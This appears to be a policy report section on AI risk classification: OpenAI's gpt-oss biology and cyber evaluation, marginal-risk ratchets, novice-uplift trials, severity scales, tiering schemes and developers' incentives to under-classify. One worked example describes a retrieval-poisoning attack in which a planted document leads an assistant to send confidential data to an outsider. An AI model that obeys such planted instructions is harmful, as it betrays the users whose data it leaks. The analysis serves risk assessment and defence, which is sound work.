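The models outscored most specialists on knowledge but were worse at repairing a faulty procedure. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528.

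Extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The researchers gave the models five simulated-network exercises that they expected a professional to solve, and no model completed any of them without hints. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of the set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system the failures would probably give the attacker away.

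OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training.

### Who could check the conclusion

The finding depends on the retrained gpt-oss being no better than o3 overall and on o3 being below High. Wallace and colleagues give good evidence for the first comparison, but the second is harder to check. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release under a non-disclosure agreement. It noted that o3 was already close to the threshold because it had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. METR therefore considered the fourth test, on published procedures, especially important.

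METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One of METR's most urgent requests was that OpenAI give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below an expert on a given test, but they can't tell whether a higher score would have changed its class.

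Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had classed ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. It reached a firmer conclusion about gpt-oss, and the model's lower scores give that some support. But without the thresholds, outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI was equally cautious about both. A mistake about ChatGPT agent would have been easier to correct than one about gpt-oss.

### Worst conceivable and worst plausible misuse

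The worst conceivable misuse of gpt-oss has no clear limit. A government could spend billions of dollars retraining it, or any other open model, for a weapons programme, so the worst-case rule would put all open models in the top class. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* instead recommends realistic descriptions of the most plausible ways that attackers could cause severe harm, including who the attackers are and what they would do with the model.

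Wallace and colleagues excluded attackers who don't need the release. A government that can build an equally good model gains little from downloading gpt-oss, so the worst harm it could do is weak evidence of the danger of publishing the weights. This is a better reason to exclude an attacker than a sense that the scenario is far-fetched.

The line is less sharp than it looks. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, which also fits within a seven-figure budget. The imagined attacker mostly lacks expertise, data and money for failed attempts, which are harder to quantify than computing time.

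### Five settings that can change the class

An assessor has to specify an attacker's skill, money, time and other tools, and decide whether to count improvements that people make to the model after release. Suppose a science graduate with $50,000, six months, a web browser and an unmodified open model could injure a few people. On a scale of Low, Serious and Catastrophic, the model is Serious. Each row below changes only one setting. The cases are invented.

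| Setting | Changed to | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | No scientific training | Low | The person cannot tell good advice from bad |
| Money | $5 million | Catastrophic | The person can hire specialists and retrain the model |
| Time | Two weeks | Low | The practical work takes longer than that |
| Other tools | Specialised design software | Catastrophic | The software does what the model cannot |
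| Later improvements | A stronger copy appears online a year later | Catastrophic | The same person starts with a better model |

The model's weights are the same in the first four rows, yet it can be assigned to any of the three classes. An assessor who publishes a class without these settings leaves out much of what determined it.

OpenAI published more of its assumptions about misuse than most developers do. It stated the attacker's skill, budget and tools, but no time limit. To account for later improvements to the model, it tried to make them itself. It acknowledged that its training data was fairly small and its software simple, so outsiders might get more from the model. Attackers also have years to work on a model that OpenAI's researchers tested before release.

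A misuse scenario needs separate skill levels for the person who improves a model and the person who misuses it, because they can be different people. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about help for novices. A novice could not do the retraining that Wallace and colleagues did, but would only need to download the result. METR notes that its review did not cover an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained gpt-oss and then published the new weights, perhaps with no bad intentions. This is a plausible route to harm from an open model, and the one OpenAI's study covers least well.

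### Comparing a release with what is already available

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities available in open models. It concluded that gpt-oss would not, because another open model scored at or near the same level on most tests. The main exception was the test on unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before the extra training. That test measures the practical knowledge that novices are most likely to lack. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

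The case for a marginal test is that withholding help attackers can already get elsewhere prevents little harm. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the help already available. Wallace and colleagues made this comparison, and they made it stricter for gpt-oss by giving the other open models no extra training.

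But the baseline can change during an assessment. SecureBio first compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the work, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in its own tests that they were competitive with gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen because two other companies had released models, even though gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous than before.

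Over many releases this becomes a ratchet. Let aₙ be the ability of the best open model after n releases, and let d be the largest increase that a reviewer would still call small. If each release only has to pass the test

aₙ − aₙ₋₁ ≤ d

then the total can rise as far as

aₙ = a₀ + n × d

Suppose the High threshold is at 100, the best open model is at 70, and reviewers accept increases of up to 5. Six releases could then reach the threshold without any failing the test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of reasoning a "slippery slope" when developers apply it to open models, and warns that overall risk could grow exponentially. Wallace and colleagues raise the same problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

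Closed models are also a poor baseline for open ones because their developers can withdraw them or strengthen their filters, while an open model stays available. In the OpenAI study, a version of o3 that rarely refuses stood in for what attackers might get by tricking the public version. If OpenAI later made o3 much harder to trick, attackers would lose that help but keep gpt-oss. An open release that gives attackers no additional help on the day it comes out can therefore give them a lot two years later.

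Two models with the same score could differ greatly in practice if one runs on a single graphics card and the other needs many. Wallace and colleagues mention that one model may be easier to run or retrain than another, or make things up less often, but they did not measure these factors.

OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools for biology avoids a ratchet in which each release makes the next easier to justify. If a model falls below the threshold, comparing it with current models can help a developer decide whether to publish it. OpenAI followed this order for gpt-oss. The ratchet returns if a developer uses a rival's release to justify publishing a model above the threshold, which OpenAI's framework allows under certain conditions.

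### A laboratory check on the test scores

The biology tests measure what a model can answer, but a person has to act on those answers to cause harm. The best public evidence on that step comes from a trial that was under way when OpenAI released gpt-oss. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

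The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The trial cannot rule out the top of the interval, where AI would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 17%, which would be a serious increase if the task were making a real weapon.

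The interval is so wide because the work was harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The smaller steps gave more information. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still suggests that AI helps modestly, and a very large benefit seems unlikely.

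*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect when novices worked only on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Hong and colleagues saw a related problem in the laboratory, where the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

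Test scores therefore seem to overstate how much these models helped novices with physical work. This supports OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, because participants gained little even with access to o3, which did at least as well as the retrained gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's tests. The support is indirect, because nobody in the trial used gpt-oss or a model retrained for biology. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

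Other evidence is less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The first result is compatible with the trial, since writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, but the second is harder to reconcile with it.

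Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That figure is a judgement, but an assessor needs an estimate like it to assign a severity class from a trial result.

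### What mid-2025 models cannot tell us

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, before any 2026 model existed, and participants had GPT-5 only in the trial's later weeks. Newer models may give fewer wrong answers, and people have had more practice using AI models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly run some biological design work on their own, which could help a wider range of people and let experts test far more designs.

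No randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot with beginners at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, but it is older than the published results of Hong and colleagues and does not fill the gap. The trial by Hong and colleagues also provides no direct evidence about skilled teams, who may be the more likely source of a catastrophe.

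Such results can go out of date quickly in cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested people at different skill levels with models from 2025, including o3 and GPT-5. On three complete attacks, AI made no statistically significant difference to most results, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. By September 2026, OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

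One of the biology trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial shows the model is more dangerous than expected, and the author says this assumption does not hold for releases that nobody can roll back. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after OpenAI released gpt-oss. If they had found a large uplift, OpenAI could have applied that finding only to its next model.

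## Severity scales and multi-factor tiers proposed for AI

OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss had crossed one threshold in biology and another in cybersecurity. Because the two areas share no scale, such tests cannot show whether a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals should rank above or below one that helps a novice grow a pathogen. Some researchers have proposed scales that grade all kinds of harm together, and others have proposed tiers that combine several facts about a system into one class.

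### Six levels of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* applies a method from nuclear and spacecraft engineering to AI. The method estimates how likely each chain of events is and how bad the result would be. The paper's Harm Severity Levels run from 1 to 6.

| Level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Events of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but not trivial | 1 | $10 million | A crash involving several cars |
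| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | An airliner crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant to be $400 billion) | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The scale also covers lost jobs, environmental damage, conflict between states and social disorder, mostly by example. It has no separate measure for violations of rights, so an assessor would have to express a biased hiring tool's harm in money or lost jobs.

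Level 1 of the AI scale begins at one death or $10 million, the same threshold as Catastrophic, the top category on the US Department of Defense's scale. The military scale grades accidents with equipment, while the AI scale needs higher levels for harm to whole societies. A class name such as "catastrophic" therefore means little without the thresholds that define it.

The death figures come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The scale starts at 21 and multiplies successive numbers together to find where each level ends:

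- Level 1: 21
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714
- Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270
- Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

Rounding these gives the starting points of levels 2 to 6. The steps between levels widen because harm from AI may cascade through society, and the starting number gives levels of a practical size. Neither reason requires this particular sequence, and no evidence suggests that disasters follow it. The widening also makes the upper levels coarse, since an event that kills 4 million people and one that kills 400 million are both level 5.

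Most of the money figures equal $10 million per death. At that rate, 40,000 deaths would equal $400 billion, so the $40 billion at level 4 looks like an error. The level 5 figure for lost jobs is almost certainly wrong too, because it is 15,000, fewer than the 200,000 at level 3. The lower levels use about 300 jobs per death, which would make the level 5 figure roughly a billion. An assessor who followed the published figures would put a $50 billion loss one level too high.

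### How a hazard gets its score

An assessor starts with the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, and its tools and access. For each one, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. This includes harm from the system doing something well or doing it badly.

Assessors next trace a path from the feature to the harm. One example in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* is an assistant that can add outside documents to its store of reference material. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the store. Later the assistant retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. The harm is a loss of privacy. Assessors can also start with a harm, such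 as a power cut, and ask what the system would need to cause it.

The assessor then gives the outcome a severity level and estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it. A simple path has three:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(somebody misuses it) × P(the misuse causes harm)

Multiplying invented figures of 50%, 2% and 5% gives 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Test results can support the estimate for a single step. For example, if testers got past a filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how often an attacker would.

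There are nine likelihood levels, most covering a tenfold range. A table combines the likelihood level with the severity level to give a risk level from 0 to 9. A Severe harm has a risk level of 7 if its chance is at least 1 in 10, and 2 if between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The assessor must also state the period covered. A chance of 1 in 3,000 over one year is about 1 in 600 over five years, which raises the likelihood level without any change in the system.

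The system's headline score is the highest risk level of any scenario. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest well-justified estimate. The method takes a maximum, as the worst-case rule does, but an unlikely disaster does not automatically give the system the top score.

A globally catastrophic outcome scores 6 even if its chance is only 1 in 100 million, and it drops to 0 only when the chance is below 1 in a trillion. The table has no level between those two figures. If an assessor of a general-purpose model can imagine any route to such an outcome and cannot call it practically impossible, the model will probably score at least 6. Scores then saturate in the upper part of the scale instead of at the very top.

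The headline score also does not reflect the number of scenarios, so ten at level 5 count the same as one. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall at each combination of severity and likelihood.

Its designers published the method in 2025 as an early spreadsheet, still in its first user tests. They accept that different teams may not get exactly the same results. Specialist reviewers liked how it breaks a scenario into steps but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Without evidence that separate teams reach similar scores, the written reasons for each estimate are probably more useful than the final number.

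### What 272 experts thought

Someone has to judge which AI hazards belong near the top of a severity scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

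The scale had five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. For each risk they rated, participants divided 100 points among the levels according to how likely they thought each outcome was by 2030. A participant could therefore indicate that a risk would probably do modest harm but had a small chance of doing enormous harm.

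Participants first assumed that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
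| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order of the five means very little. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could count as either a dangerous capability or a weapon.

Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed cost-effective safeguards, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. No risk fell below 5%.

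The experts disagreed most about the extremes, especially the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk, but not on severity, because participants had answered the severity question with a spread of probabilities instead of one answer. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it. Ratings of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard in 81% of cases, and ratings of "moderately vulnerable" in 14%. When participants chose the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

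The probabilities deserve less weight than the broad grouping of risks. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Participants rated only the risks in their own field, and people who choose to study a danger may be unusually worried about it. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though the tournaments covered only events that killed about 800 million people.

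The survey also rated the dangers of AI in general, not of particular systems. Its ratings can help an assessor decide which hazards to examine first, but a high rating for cyberattacks does not mean that every chatbot belongs in a high severity class.

### Tiers that change over a system's life

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. It proposes tiers based on expected harm, which combines severity with likelihood, and recommends agreeing on each tier's safeguards in advance. The lead author of the six-level scale also co-wrote *Risk Tiers*.

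Caputo and colleagues give an example with four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". An 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. They present these numbers only as illustrations and propose no actual limits, because they think governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept.

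A developer would class the same system several times:

- **Before training:** the developer forecasts the system's abilities from its planned computing power, data and design. A high forecast triggers some protections at once, such as security against theft.
- **During training:** tests at intervals show whether the forecast was too low.
- **After the main training run:** further tests measure the basic model, and the developer combines the results with information about likely attackers.
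- **After fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards:** the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.
- **After release:** the developer reassesses the system if its abilities or the threats around it change substantially.

A model could therefore move into a higher tier, even if the model itself had not changed, because someone found a new way past its refusals or built a tool that made it more capable.

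Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical estimates where good records exist. They suggest starting with cybersecurity, because organisations already report attacks and AI will probably cause small incidents before large ones. If numbers would be too unreliable, they recommend using representative scenarios, and using capability alone only if scenarios do not work either. OpenAI's High and Critical levels would be a last resort on this ordering. All the tiers would include a safety margin, which would be larger where measurements are poor and the possible harm is greater.

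Safeguards can move a system into a lower tier because they reduce the likelihood of harm. This safeguard credit risks circular reasoning. Caputo and colleagues partly guard against that by saying that extremely capable systems may belong in an unacceptable tier, whatever their safeguards, as long as attackers can remove or get around them. The proposal would be stronger if they also specified which tier's standard of evidence applies to the safeguards. It is still an outline, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on a real model.

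### The highest tier on any axis

Estimating likelihood takes time and invites argument. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, from September 2026, avoids it by grading a system on four axes, each from 1 to 3. The final tier T is the highest of the four grades:

T = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

The tiers mainly determine who may use a system. Anybody could use Tier 1 systems, which are for learning. Tier 2 is for research and development, and users of its more capable systems might have to register and prove their identity. Only vetted organisations could use Tier 3 systems, and developers could not publish the weights.

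Capability depends on training compute, general test scores and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests for dangerous abilities carry the most weight at the line between Tiers 2 and 3. Autonomy has its own scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3. The domain axis covers uses such as defence, aviation and critical infrastructure. The last axis covers the developer's declared purpose and the evidence that the system is safe.

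A developer could not get a lower tier by describing its product modestly. A system sold for education would still be in Tier 3 if it had Tier 3 capability. This closes a gap in the EU's high-risk class, where a provider can keep a product out by the way it describes it. The proposal also recommends that an independent body assign the tiers.

But taking the highest grade on any axis brings saturation back. Suppose that each axis, used alone, would put 20% of systems in Tier 3. If the axes are independent of one another, the share in Tier 3 is:

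1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

The share would be only 20% if the same systems were at the top of every axis, and 80% if no system were at the top of more than one. Unlike uses, the four axes cannot multiply without limit, but they can still come to cover more systems. Some coding agents on sale already meet autonomy level 3, which means working for long periods with authority to act on the user's behalf. As such products become common, the autonomy axis alone could fill the top tier.

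The rule can also rate a system too low, because it takes only the maximum grade. A system graded 2 on all four axes is in Tier 2, the same as one with a single 2 and three 1s. The proposal includes autonomy on the grounds that it multiplies the damage from any misuse or malfunction. If that is right, moderate capability combined with moderate autonomy should count for more than either alone.

Assessors can apply the rule quickly, and a company cannot use a good result on one axis to excuse a bad one on another. The rule may be a sensible first filter for deciding which systems need a closer look, but it is less suitable for assigning the final class.

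### One office assistant under three rules

To show how much the choice of rule matters, this example extends the office assistant from the discussion of the EU's high-risk class. The assistant can now also browse the web and write and run code, and it works overnight without asking for approval. The figures below are invented, cover one year, and count a death as a $10 million loss.

| Scenario | Harm | Severity level | Chance | Risk level | Expected loss |
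|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted document makes it leak customers' files | $50 million | 1 | 1 in 5 | 4 | $10 million |
| It writes the same flaw into many companies' software, and criminals exploit it | $10 billion | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | $2 million |
| It helps a group to start an outbreak | 100,000 deaths | 4 | 1 in 5 million | 3 | $200,000 |

If the assessor uses only the worst severity, the outbreak puts the assistant at level 4, Devastating. The developer would have to concentrate on biology tests, although the outbreak is by far the least likely of the three events.

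Under the any-axis rule, the assistant is in Tier 3 because it works for long periods with authority to act, even if its capability scores a 2 and its ordinary office work a 1. An ordinary office could no longer sign up for it. If the developer made the assistant ask for approval at each important step, it would fall to Tier 2. That change would reduce some risks, but it would do little about a user who wanted help with a weapon and would approve every step.

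A likelihood-weighted rule gives the assistant a risk level of 4 out of 9. Its total expected loss, the sum of each chance multiplied by each loss, is:

$10 million + $2 million + $0.2 million = $12.2 million

The leak accounts for 82% of this, so on these assumptions the developer's time seems best spent mainly on how the assistant handles outside documents.

But adding one unlikely catastrophe can change the result greatly. Suppose the assessor adds a pandemic that kills 500 million people, with a chance of 1 in 50 million. The risk level rises to 6, and the pandemic adds $100 million to the expected loss, about eight times as much as everything else combined. If its chance were 1 in 5 billion, it would add only $1 million. No practical test could distinguish those two probabilities. Even ruling out the higher one with 95% confidence from experience would take about 150 million years of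 use without a pandemic.

Weighting by likelihood therefore works best for harms that happen often enough to count, such as data leaks. For the rarest and most severe harms, an assessor can more reliably ask whether a realistic attacker could cause them at all and, if so, require strong evidence.

### Where the catastrophic line falls

Laws, companies and researchers set the thresholds for their top severity tiers at very different points. The last column below shows where each threshold would fall on the six-level scale if level 4 begins at $400 billion.

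| Source and term | People | Money | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, "Catastrophic" | 1 death | $10 million | 1 |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 2 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Apparently the same as California | Apparently the same as California | 2 |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 3 or 4 |
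| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | 4 by deaths, 3 by money |
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, "globally catastrophic" | 500 million deaths | $400 trillion | 6 |

New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, but the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to follow the definition in SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

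An AI-enabled cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would exceed California's threshold for financial damage but fall far below OpenAI's. A company could therefore have to address this risk under the law while ignoring it when it sets the model's capability level.

A lower threshold does not always cover more cases. California counts only harm from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $5 million each would not qualify, although they would cost $5 billion in total. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The office assistant's software flaw causes $10 billion in damage, well above the threshold, but would probably fall outside the definition because human criminals carry out the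 attack.

The thresholds also imply different exchange rates between money and lives. Dividing the money figure by the number of people gives $10 million per person for the Department of Defense and $20 million for California, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The figure for Saeri and colleagues is $100,000, so a purely financial disaster reached the top of their scale much more easily than a deadly one. This may help explain why participants gave so many risks, including false information, a substantial chance of catastrophe, although some may have had damage to democracy in mind.

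Saeri and colleagues first planned to set the financial threshold for their top severity class at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. At the lower threshold, existing problems such as cybercrime would have been in the top class, and the scale could not have separated them from anything worse.

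## Developers' incentives to claim a lower class

Under most of the schemes described so far, the developer makes the initial classification of its own system and then bears the consequences. A lower class saves money on testing; the laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million and took more than a year. It also avoids delays like OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026. It allows weaker security against theft and avoids some limits on sale, such as OpenAI's restriction of Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

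A developer that claims too low a class risks fines, lawsuits from people the system harms, and the loss of customers' trust. But most of the possible harm would fall on others. If a model helped somebody start an outbreak, its developer could not pay hundreds of billions of dollars in compensation, so the threat of a lawsuit deters developers less than the size of the harm would suggest.

### When a lower class pays

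Suppose a developer knows that its model belongs in the higher class. Considering only money, it gains by claiming the lower class if:

S > p × F

Here S is the saving, p is the chance that somebody finds out and imposes a penalty, and F is the penalty. For providers of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act limits the fine to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover, the largest possible fine is:

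F = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The companies below are invented.

| Company | Saving from the lower class | Largest fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €20 billion | €30 million in testing and security | €600 million | 5% |
| The same company, about to launch a product | The same, plus three months' delay at €100 million a month | €600 million | 55% |
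| Turnover of €200 million | €30 million in testing and security | €15 million | No chance is high enough |

The large company has little reason to falsely claim a lower class to avoid the cost of tests and security, but a strong reason if the higher class would delay a launch. The small company would profit from a false claim even if it were certain to be fined. These figures assume the maximum fine. If the Commission fined the large company a quarter of the maximum, it would have to penalise 20% of false claims, instead of 5%, to remove the gain from avoiding €30 million of tests and security.

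American penalties are much lower. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. Ten violations would cost at most $28 million, which is less than a saving of $30 million. At these rates, most of the deterrence has to come from lawsuits and lost trust.

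A developer often does not know which class its model belongs in. If q is the chance that the model belongs in the higher class, and d is the chance of a penalty if it does, the lower class pays if:

S > q × d × F

If q is 30% and d is 20%, the large company expects to lose €36 million by claiming the lower class, slightly more than the €30 million it would save. If it believed q was 20%, the expected loss would be €24 million, and claiming the lower class would be profitable. A company can keep its estimate of q low by testing less thoroughly, so the incentive affects how it tests a model as well as how it classifies the results.

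A company that writes its own threshold can avoid a fine without breaking any rule. It can set the threshold too high, report truthfully that its model is below it, and comply with its framework.

### Ways to reach a lower class

The cases so far include four moves that can lower a class or what the class requires:

- narrowing the stated purpose, as an office assistant's provider could do by excluding recruitment under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines;
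- redefining the threshold, as Anthropic did when it moved from one that covered speeding up expert teams to one that requires a model to replace a specialist;
- counting safeguards early, as Boeing did when it assumed that pilots would correct its MCAS software;
- choosing a favourable baseline, as OpenAI could do under its clause on rivals' releases, which can lower the required safeguards without changing a model's level.

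Each move can also be legitimate. A provider that actually prevents its assistant from ranking job applicants has made it safer, and a company may learn that its old threshold was based on the wrong measure. An assessor therefore needs to see the evidence for the change.

Illinois has tried to limit the choice of baseline. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, defines "catastrophic risk" to exclude information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer may therefore cite a library book as a baseline but not a rival's chatbot, which prevents each company's release from justifying the next one. A developer could still raise its threshold, but the bill requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks,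 with a justification, within 30 days.

### Reasons to prefer a higher class

A high class can also be useful to a developer. It tells customers that the model is among the most capable available, and it gives the company a respectable reason to choose who may use it. If A is the commercial value of the higher class, and C is the cost that the lower class avoids, the saving becomes:

S = C − A

If the higher class costs a company €30 million but brings in €35 million of extra business, the company has no financial reason to seek the lower class. This holds only while the higher class is rare, because customers can't use the label to tell leading models apart once they all have it.

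Strict rules can also cost a developer's rivals more than they cost the developer. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported California's two new laws on AI auditors and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because it expected them to add to a patchwork of different rules. OpenAI already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, so it would probably need to do less new work to comply than a competitor that does not. Developers of open-weight models would have more trouble complying because they lose control of their safeguards after release.

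None of this shows that OpenAI wants the rules for that reason, since a company sincerely worried about its rivals' models would ask for the same law. Either way, the motive to overstate a class is less dangerous than the motive to understate it, although overstating can keep useful models from people who need them.

### How companies' own rules score

Companies' published frameworks are the main evidence of how much discretion developers leave themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each criterion, a company could score from 0%,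 if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
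| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal without developing new practices.

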